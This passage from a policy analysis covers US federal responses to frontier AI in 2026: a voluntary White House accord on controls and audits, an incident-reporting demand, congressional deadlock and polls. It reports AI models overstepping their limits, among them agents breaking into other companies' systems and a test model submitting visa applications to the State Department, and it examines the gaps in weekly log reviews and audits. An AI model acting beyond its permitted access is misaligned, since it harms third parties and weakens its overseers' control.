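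The claim about bankruptcy is weak for the companies a limited rule would cover. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu. The illustrative compliance cost of $20 million a year is 0.001% of $2 trillion. Trump may have had much heavier regulation in mind, such as a forced slowdown, which would make the worry more reasonable.

Trump's remark about a strong president amounts to saying that the office already has enough power. He names no statute in the posts that Schwartz quotes, but he does have some powers, as Anthropic found out in June. However, a president has to know about a danger before he can act on it, and OpenAI knew about its agents' behavior before any official did. Even someone who trusts Trump's judgment completely and wants no new controls on AI therefore has a reason to want a law that makes companies tell him about dangers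 they find.

### The accord of 29 September

Fifteen days after these posts, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the September 2026 accord at the White House. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia, according to Mascellino. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed. Microsoft, which had joined the testing agreements in May, was not among the signatories. That day Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

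The accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that each company promises four layers of control and audit. The dates in the last column come from the December meeting, as the accord set none.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from entering other systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
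| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so it is broader than the June order. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

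Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to have a safety framework and an outside audit. But the Act would also require them to publish information, report incidents to the government and meet standards set by someone else, and none of the four layers requires any of these.

An auditor under the accord can only assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended." Suppose a developer plans to review its agents' activity every Friday, and the agents break into another company on a Tuesday. If the developer reviews the logs that Friday, the auditor can report that the control operated as intended. A useful audit would also cover whether a weekly review was enough. The board committee could raise that question, but at a company whose founder controls the shareholder votes, even independent directors depend on the founder to keep their seats.

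The accord has no penalty for violations. According to Basu, Trump called it "morally binding," compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing." The only possible legal route is through the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive their customers and whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a leader of the AI task force. A company would be taking a risk if it told customers an outside auditor had checked its models when none had, but it would be much safer if it did nothing and made no such claim. The administration's AI Action Plan also called for reviewing FTC actions that burden AI companies, so an FTC lawsuit seems unlikely.

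The signatories left room for stronger measures in the accord, which reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start," and Zuckerberg used almost the same words, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). But Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President Vance spoke that day of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord's sentence about laws doesn't commit any signatory to support one. Its main value may be that any company that later calls all such laws unworkable will have to explain why it signed.

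### A "mandatory" report with no penalty

The White House came closest to imposing a binding duty in October. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. An official said that the department had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised the department's systems. The next day, the AI task force declared that AI companies must disclose and fix such incidents. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarizes an Axios report.

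The task force's demand of 9 October 2026 almost certainly isn't a legal duty. If it were, the prediction of 2024 would have failed that day. The task force's statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, the task force has no rulemaking power of its own, and Aydogan mentions no statute behind the demand. The White House could have tried to invoke one, as Biden did when he used the Defense Production Act to demand information from the same companies. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, six days after the demand, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

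Companies may still obey the directive. The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," and a developer that remembers Fable 5 will not assume the warning is empty. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the task force, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Because the duty to report carries an unstated threat, it may well produce more reports than the 2023 promises did, many of which outsiders could not check.

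It has serious drawbacks as a way to get information, though. Companies cannot tell what counts as an incident, how soon they must report it or what will happen if they don't. An official can go easy on one company and punish another for the same delay, the kind of discretion that libertarian critics of regulation usually object to. In the visa case, Anthropic reported its own model's behavior and got a public warning about late notification and a week of headlines. A competitor with a similar problem and no legal duty to report it might decide to say nothing.

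A statute would have done better on most of these points, though the case would have tested its definitions. The first application reached the State Department in May, and Anthropic reported it more than four months later. Whether that delay would have broken the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit depends on when Anthropic found out and whether filling in a public form counts as loss of control. California's SB 53 would probably not have covered the case, because nobody was hurt.

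### The December deadlines

On 3 December, officials from the task force met the six companies and agreed the dates in the table. The White House published the dates on its X account that evening, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The published list names SpaceX, whereas the accord named xAI, another of Musk's companies.

The dates make the promises easier to check. Before December, a company could say it was still working on all four layers, and nobody could have contradicted it. From 1 January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. A company that hires one on 1 March will be 60 days late. It will owe no fine, but anyone who asks will learn of the delay.

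The companies must hire auditors by 31 December, but the minimum standards for their controls aren't due until 31 January, so for the first month an auditor may have no agreed standard to audit against. The board committees should aim to meet by the day the standards come into force, so their first meetings will probably review plans rather than results. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every date on the list and still have no completed audit in 2027.

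The best argument for this approach is speed. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls 93 days after the companies signed the accord. The first audits under Illinois's law are not due until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessments might begin 18 months after enactment. If the dangers are as close as Amodei believes, an imperfect audit in early 2027 could be more useful than a good one in 2028. That depends on whether the companies take the process seriously, and the first reports will provide the earliest evidence.

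The task force's 120 days run out around 12 February, shortly after the last of these dates, so it could use the companies' performance to decide what to recommend. The case for a voluntary approach would be stronger if all six companies had hired competent auditors, but a failure by two or three to do so would be hard to dismiss.

### Alarm, company interests and the election

Security officials' alarm best explains the June order. The financial warnings began soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the order matches those officials' fears. It concerns hacking, gives the main decision to the NSA and directs the Treasury to look for software flaws. An order written to please voters would probably have mentioned children or jobs, and Trump would have signed it in front of cameras.

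Alarm does not explain the terms, because the same officials were just as worried on 21 May, when Trump refused to sign. The cut from 90 days to 30 is more consistent with the companies' interests, although those that wanted 14 days did not get them. O'Brien reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the signed version, but the industry was divided over what it wanted. Anthropic proposed a federal regulator with real powers that same month, and in September Trump publicly questioned why industry leaders were asking to be regulated. The White House had still not backed a statute by then, as it would have if it took its policy from Anthropic.

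Company interests explain the accord better when one considers that all six companies had to sign it, so it could require no more than the least willing of them would accept. Zuckerberg described it as an accord "that the whole industry could come to." If one company had refused to publish its audits, that promise would have had to be dropped even if the other five had agreed to it. The companies also had commercial reasons to want a public show of safety that week. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

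The July break-in and the disclosures after it also influenced the accord's wording. The accord requires controls so that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." The June order had no such requirement, and Mascellino connects the wording to the incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. The wording is better evidence of the incidents' influence than the timing alone, because much else was happening in September.

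The election on 3 November is the hardest influence to judge. The accord came five weeks before it, when, as Schwartz noted, many voters disagreed with Trump's position on AI and data centers. A televised promise from six famous executives was an easy way to look responsible. But Trump had called those voters' fears a hoax seven weeks before the election, which he would not have done if he were mainly trying to win them over. The December deadlines also came a month after the election, too late to win votes, though Democrats had by then won both houses of Congress, and the administration may have wanted to show that it didn't need a law. The election probably influenced when Trump held the ceremony and how public it was, but there is little sign that it changed what he was willing to require.

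Officials, companies and voters could each persuade Trump to do something, but none of them persuaded him to impose a duty on anyone in any of these steps. His own opinion explains this better than those three pressures do. He thinks rules would slow American companies and help China, and he has said so consistently since 2025.

### A promise after every shock

The prediction held in 2026, by the test set out at the start. The White House responded to Mythos, the summer's break-ins and the visa applications, but as of 6 December no developer had a new legal duty because of them.

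Three serious shocks without a binding rule are moderate evidence that such shocks are unlikely to push the administration into one. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that one person believed each shock had a 30% chance of leading to a binding rule and another believed the chance was 5%. The first would have given three shocks without a rule a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and the second about 86%. Somebody who had trusted both equally should now favor the second by roughly five to two. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because the same president made all three decisions, so they are not independent.

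It was unrealistic to expect a final rule by December after a break-in in July, since Commerce took more than ten months after Biden's 2023 order just to propose its reporting rule. The task force's failure to discuss a rule at its first official meeting is more telling. The administration has been readier to challenge a state's rules in court. According to Pillsbury, the Justice Department intervened in support of xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

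Most forecasters also wrongly expected the government to lose interest in how companies test their models. It asked for early access to the models, demanded reports of incidents and got a promise of outside audits, and each request was more specific than the one before. No one would have predicted this from the revocation of Biden's order alone, and the requests make a later statute somewhat easier to imagine.

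The audits could make Congress more or less likely to require them by law. A company that already pays an auditor loses little from such a requirement, and it gains if its competitors must do the same. But opponents of the FRONTIER Act can now argue that the largest companies are doing much of this without a law. The auditors' first reports would help settle that argument, but the companies have not promised to publish them.

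## What Congress has passed, blocked and left undone

The Congress elected in 2024 ends on 3 January 2027. By early December 2026 it had passed no law requiring AI developers to test their models for severe risks, publish a safety framework or report an incident. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported that members of both chambers had introduced "dozens" of AI bills by mid-September. That loose count includes bills to help the industry grow as well as bills to regulate it, and a count of every bill that mentions AI would be higher.

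The number of AI laws enacted also depends on the definition. The TAKE IT DOWN Act qualifies if the definition includes deepfakes, but its removal requirement applies to websites. The annual defense acts instruct the Pentagon on AI. Under any reasonable definition, Congress has enacted no law that imposes a safety duty on developers of frontier models.

Most of the bills stalled early in the legislative process. In August, The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026) reported that no federal framework had left committee, five months after the White House sent Congress its blueprint. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The majority party's leaders decide which bills get a vote, so a bill can have majority support and never get one.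 In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a fairly weak measure on the electricity costs of AI as the only thing Congress could plausibly pass before the election. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

### Three attempts to stop the states

Congress came closer to limiting state AI laws than to writing a federal one. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans had 53 seats. But Senate rules limit such a bill to provisions that affect spending or taxes, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

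Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, then decided it would still endanger state laws protecting children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to strike the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

The ban had more support than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other senators who had backed it voted to strike it once he had clearly lost. Senators also didn't have to say whether they would accept preemption in return for federal rules, because the budget bill offered no such rules.

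That autumn, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. Trump publicly backed the idea. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and the leaders had no agreed federal standard to offer Democrats in exchange. Some Republicans also objected to overriding their own states. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for preemption. Trump signed his order against state AI laws about a week later.

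Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported that by June 2026 the White House was negotiating with senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In exchange, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age-verification requirement and the NO FAKES Act, which covers unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and faces. Blackburn, who led the work on the text, had argued a year earlier that Congress should protect children before it stopped the states from doing so, and the package would have done both at once.

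The package had not become law by December. Its main weakness was probably that each addition brought its own opponents. Free-speech groups objected to it, and a senator who disliked either age checks or preemption had a reason to vote against the whole package. It also needed at least seven Democratic votes to end debate, but it offered nothing to a senator worried mainly about stolen model weights. The package put no federal safety duty on developers, so its passage would have supported the forecasters' view.

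Supporters of preemption went from offering nothing to offering three online-safety measures within a year. They will have to offer more after the midterms because, with 44 Republican senators, a preemption bill will need 16 Democrats instead of seven to end debate. Democratic leaders will also have to agree to schedule it.

### The deadlock of September 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face and the industry's own warnings gave Congress a good reason to act before the election. But on 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no bill seemed to have enough support to pass.

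Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to, and that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development. He had some evidence for self-regulation. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI joined Anthropic that month in pledging to slow development, and paused training of its most capable models. But two companies cannot bind their competitors. Johnson's warning about a moratorium does not apply to the reporting duties in the FRONTIER Act, which contains no moratorium.

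In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not released it, but aides told Roll Call that it built on their AI innovation and accountability bill, which got through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz was also involved and hoped to hold a committee vote if the parties could agree. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, did not expect any solution to be ready for a vote.

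Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. She wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, opposed a light-touch approach and rejected preemption if the federal standard was too weak. She has also published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Her conditions matter more now than in September because she is in line to chair the committee.

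Republicans who wanted action on AI mostly wanted the industry to go first. Tillis rejected Trump's word "hoax," but he thought companies should work out their own rules and Congress could then write some of them into law. Hawley wanted his bill with Blumenthal to formalize the testing that the administration was doing informally. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

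Democrats were divided as well. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had described a split between members ready to compromise and members who wanted sweeping rules. The preemption clause in the Obernolte–Trahan bill put off some Democrats. The party also had a reason to wait, since it expected to win the election seven weeks away and could hope to write the bill itself afterward.

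Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described three bills from individual senators, none of them scheduled for a vote. One was Hawley's. Another, from Bernie Sanders, would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The third, from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was much narrower. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required developers to build in a way for humans to shut a system down. The Senate blocked it that month (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

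Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to Lau and colleagues. Fast-tracking usually requires every senator to agree to let a bill pass without a full debate. One objection can stop it, so the failed attempts do not show how many senators would have voted for the bills.

### The new seats and the votes they leave to find

By 3 December, Democrats had won 260 House seats and Republicans 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). No party has won a larger House majority since 1990, when Democrats took 267 seats (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) lists the candidates. Democrats gained nine Senate seats and will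 have 56, counting two independents who sit with them.

The table applies the thresholds in Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* to the latest totals. It assumes that every member votes, all Democrats vote yes and Republicans win both runoffs.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of all Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 | 0% |
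| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 | 17% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

If Democrats win both runoffs, they will need 28 House Republicans, instead of 30, to override a veto. The Senate is harder, though much less so than before. The 47 Democrats in the outgoing Senate were 13 votes short of ending debate and 20 short of an override.

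Ending debate in the Senate takes three-fifths of the whole chamber, so a Republican's absence doesn't help a bill's supporters. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting, so absences lower the number of votes needed. If five Republicans stayed away, 64 votes out of 95 would be enough, and Democrats would need eight Republicans instead of 11. A Republican who liked an AI bill but feared Trump could help it by staying away rather than voting against him.

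House leaders can pass a bill without Republican votes even if 42 Democrats oppose it. In the Senate, ending debate takes one more Republican vote for every Democrat who votes no.

Finding four Republicans seems possible. Hawley and Kennedy have both written AI safety bills. *16年来在参议院最大优势！民主党人未来能做什么？* (孙, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that David McCuan, a political scientist at Sonoma State University, named Rand Paul, Lisa Murkowski and Cruz as senators who might work with Democrats. McCuan was talking about legislation in general, and Paul is a doubtful prospect for an AI bill because he usually opposes new federal regulation.

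Finding 30 Republicans in the House looks much harder. Those whose names are on recent AI safety bills include Obernolte, Moran, Maloy and Mike Lawler, who has a bill with the Democrat Josh Gottheimer on standards for tracking AI agents. They would be a small part of the 30 even if all had won re-election.

The gap between four and 11 senators may be smaller than it looks, though. Sarah Binder, who studies Congress at Brookings and George Washington University, told Stevenson that few senators are near the ideological center. A bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might therefore attract a dozen or more, which would be enough for an override. But some of the dozen would probably drop out after a veto, because defying a president of their own party is harder than letting a bill come to a vote.

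Democrats could also abolish the 60-vote rule with only 51 votes. Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer as majority leader on 1 December, reportedly by 38 votes to 12 (Rosenberg 2026, *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises ‘Economic Populism’*). His challenger, Chris Van Hollen, wanted to abolish the rule, while Schumer has refused to commit himself (Mesa, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*). Binder doubts that Democrats will abolish it, because Trump could still veto whatever they passed. A budget bill would avoid the 60-vote rule, but Trump could still veto it, and a duty to report incidents has too little to do with taxes or spending to be included in one.

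Votes in the old Congress are a poor guide to how the new one will vote. The 99–1 vote concerned a ban on state laws with nothing in return. None of the summer's 11 bills had come to a House vote by mid-September, so few members have had to take a public position on whether developers should be required to report incidents. Dozens of seats have since changed hands, and Johnson will no longer decide what the House votes on.

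Votes in 2027 could also overstate support for stricter bills. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute expects Democrats to pass some popular bills knowing that Trump will veto them. Members can safely support a stricter bill if they know it won't become law, but some might not vote for it if Trump were ready to sign it.

### What Democrats plan for January

Democrats are preparing many AI bills, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Trahan plans to push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for a law clarifying that companies can be liable when their AI systems act harmfully. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI developers. Schumer said one of his priorities would be protecting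 consumers from higher energy costs linked to data centers, a goal that does not involve regulating models.

Some of these plans would be much harder to pass than others. A new agency would need money, staff and a long list of powers, and Republicans could object to each. A bill requiring incident reports could be a few pages long. Stevenson recalls that Bill Clinton's health plan never came to a final vote even though his party controlled Congress, while a narrower bipartisan law on health insurance passed later. One precedent from another field does not prove much, but it is a reason for Democrats to hesitate before starting with the agency.

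They also have to settle who writes the bill. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were debating the best way to establish guardrails quickly. Several committees currently handle AI, and a select committee could deal with it in one place. However, a new committee takes time to staff, and many select committees can investigate but cannot send a bill to the floor. If this one lacked that power, Cantwell's committee would probably still have to write the law. Giving the new committee that power would take some control over the law from Cantwell and other chairs, who may resist.

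Democrats can investigate AI companies without Republican votes or the president's signature. In October, Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools did things their designers did not intend. From January, Democratic committee chairs can back such requests with subpoenas. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath.

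A subpoena has legal force, which the AI task force's October demand for incident reports almost certainly lacks. But a committee has to know what to ask for, which it usually learns after something has gone wrong, and a company can fight a subpoena in court. California's attorney general says subpoenas to OpenAI produced little, and a congressional committee might do no better.

Democrats can also force votes on cabinet departments' rules. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can overturn a recent agency rule with a resolution that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Because a repeal also counts as a rule, Democrats could try to overturn the Department of Health and Human Services' removal of its transparency requirements for health software, if the department finishes it. Trump could veto the resolution, so the main effect might be to make Republicans vote in public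 on a very limited disclosure duty.

### "Mr. Veto" and the reasons to sign

Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, according to Giella. He was threatening Democratic bills in general, so the remark is weak evidence of how he would treat an AI bill with Republican sponsors. 孙 reports that Trump has also expressed interest in working with Democrats, giving immigration and health care, but not AI, as examples. His September posts against AI regulation are better evidence, and they suggest he would veto an AI bill.

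Congress could make AI rules harder to veto by adding them to a bill that must pass, because a president cannot veto one section of a bill and sign the rest. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, suggested this to Reuters and said he thought legislation was much more likely than people expect. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the yearly defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the liability shield for internet services. Congress overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Many Republicans who rarely opposed Trump opposed him on this because they wanted the defense bill.

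But an AI provision can be dropped in negotiations over the final text, even after one chamber has passed it. In 2025 the attempt to add preemption failed, and so did a provision on chips. That October the Senate passed a defense bill that would have required makers of advanced AI chips to offer them to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against the provision, and the final bill left it out. Because the provision was an export control, it would not have counted against the prediction even if it had become law.

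Democrats will have more control over the text in 2027, since they will lead the committees that negotiate it. They will still need four Republican senators to end debate. The defense bill usually passes in December, so a rule attached to it would probably not become law before the end of 2027. Spending bills are due earlier, by 30 September, but a fight over AI in one could contribute to a government shutdown, and few Democrats would want to be blamed for that.

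Trump's best reason to sign an AI bill is that only Congress can reliably preempt state AI laws. His White House was still trying to negotiate a trade for preemption in June, and he might accept incident reporting to get a single national standard.

The election has made a federal AI bill more likely to reach Trump, but he is less likely to have a reason to sign it, because Democrats may no longer be offering what he wants. Trahan's November revision would turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a floor, so states could set stricter rules.

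A bill with a ceiling might lose ten Democratic senators and need 14 Republicans to end debate. Those votes would not be hard to get if Trump endorsed the bill, and Congress would not need to override a veto. A bill with a floor might keep all 56 Democrats and need only four Republicans to reach his desk, but overriding his veto would take the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

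The sides might agree on a federal ceiling, which states could not exceed, for a single subject. Congress could set one national deadline and one form for incident reports, and leave frameworks, audits and child safety to the states. Developers would avoid some duplicate paperwork, and the states would keep most of their powers. Democrats would have to check the definition of an incident carefully, because states could no longer fill its gaps. Trump might consider the relief too small, since in June his negotiators were asking for three years without state AI regulation.

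## What polls, campaign spending and forecasts say

Overriding a veto of an AI bill would require dozens of Republicans in Congress to vote against their own president. Their voters might not mind, since most Republican voters tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI. But very few people in either party choose a candidate based on that issue.

### Support for rules

In a 2025 survey, Gallup asked a national sample of adults whether the government should maintain its rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

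AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, ten days after Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

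Other pollsters asked about regulation more directly. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that 66% wanted more regulation, up from 60% the previous December (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a Fox News poll of registered voters, run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). The table adds two surveys of likely voters. One is an unsigned survey called *Trump and AI*. The other, reported by the Star-Telegram, is by AIPI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules.

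| Poll | Date | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Fox News | May 2026 | Put the public interest before innovation | – | 83% | 77% | 82% |
| AIPI | June 2026 | Support a "formal review process" for AI models | – | 76% | 64% | 63% |
| *Trump and AI* | September 2026 | Prioritize safety over innovation | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
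| AP-NORC | September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% | – |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | Want more regulation | 66% | 74% | 61% | 56% |

Majorities of Republicans agree in every row. But none of the questions mentions incident reports or published safety frameworks, so the polls measure a general wish for caution better than they measure support for any particular bill.

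People who want AI rules do not necessarily trust the government to write or enforce them. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 44% of adults had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or none. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found that by February 2026 Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. This is probably because Trump now runs the government. Neither party has an advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

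This distrust may explain why more Americans told Gallup they wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release (72%) than wanted the government (48%) or the companies themselves (37%) to do it. The FRONTIER Act's auditors and verification organizations fit that preference better than a new federal agency would. But MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a "bipartisan government agency" to regulate AI, though the word "bipartisan" probably increased support.

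### How wording changes the answers

Gallup asked about *maintaining* rules, although hardly any federal AI safety rules existed in 2025. Someone who would hesitate to create a new regulator may be happy to keep rules that supposedly already exist. This may partly explain the 14-point gap between Gallup's result and Navigator's, though the surveys were also a year apart and used different samples.

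Gallup deserves credit for mentioning that safety rules could slow AI development, since many pollsters ask about regulation without naming any drawback. But slower development is vague, and the question omitted the drawback Trump emphasizes, which is falling behind China. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup did not ask people to choose between safety rules and staying ahead of China. If it had, fewer than 80% might have chosen the rules.

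An advocacy group's poll can mislead even when the group reports it accurately. Harbath writes in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, a report for the Rainey Center, that 81% of voters think it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have "a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection." A voter who cares only about jobs can agree with that, and so can one who wants a clear plan to deregulate. The figure shows that voters want candidates to have thought about AI, but it doesn't show that 81% support federal rules.

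AIPI's result looks more trustworthy than one might expect from a campaign group. It found 64% support among Republicans, well below Gallup's 79% and close to Navigator's 61%. A formal review of models is more specific and demanding than "rules," and people seem to become more cautious when they hear what a rule would involve.

A survey experiment from October 2026 measured the effect of question wording, though on data centers rather than safety rules. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the firm TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them.

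The gap between the two halves was 24 points. With about 976 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about five. Asking people "how much" suggests to them that the answer is more than nothing. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low figure, but the random split makes the difference between the halves hard to dismiss.

### How much the issue matters to voters

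The same difference in method explains most of the argument over whether 2026 was an AI election. NBC's exit poll let voters call any number of issues a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. It found that 56% said this of AI and data centers, compared with 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living and 74% for the war in Iran. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) nonetheless took the exit polls to mean that data centers were a top issue for a majority.

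Few voters name AI or data centers as their most important issue. In TrueDot's survey, 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, placing them 14th out of 15. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last, at 1%, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Yet when Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers. Many voters would evidently welcome action against the AI industry even though the issue didn't decide their vote.

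Local votes on data centers were far more one-sided. Lundry counted 47 local measures, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Its average share was 81% where the ballot asked whether people wanted data centers. It averaged 51% in the five measures that set up a procedure, such as a public vote on large developments, without mentioning data centers. Five measures are too few to prove much, and one was a vote of 430 people in a North Dakota town. Still, a federal duty to report incidents is also a procedure, so its supporters have little reason to expect margins as large as those for bans on data centers near voters' homes.

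Voters who oppose data centers are often concerned about electricity costs. Higher bills were the most common worry in TrueDot's survey, at 23%, while 15% named harms from AI itself. A member of Congress could satisfy many of these voters by protecting them from higher bills, without regulating AI models.

Two analyses published after the election fit this evidence. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), called AI "a newly prominent issue" and expected it to top the new Congress's agenda. The firm was describing what candidates talked about, and its examples were lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, not catastrophic risk. In January, Axios' *Five things to watch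 on AI policy in 2026* (2026) had predicted that AI issues would motivate voters "like never before," which was probably right, but only because AI had barely motivated them until then.

Because voters give AI low priority, Republican members of Congress have some freedom on the issue. Few voters would punish or reward a vote for an AI safety bill. In the *Trump and AI* survey, 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. Defying Trump on AI should therefore be safer for a Republican than defying him on immigration, where his supporters have firmer opinions.

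### Campaign money and what it bought

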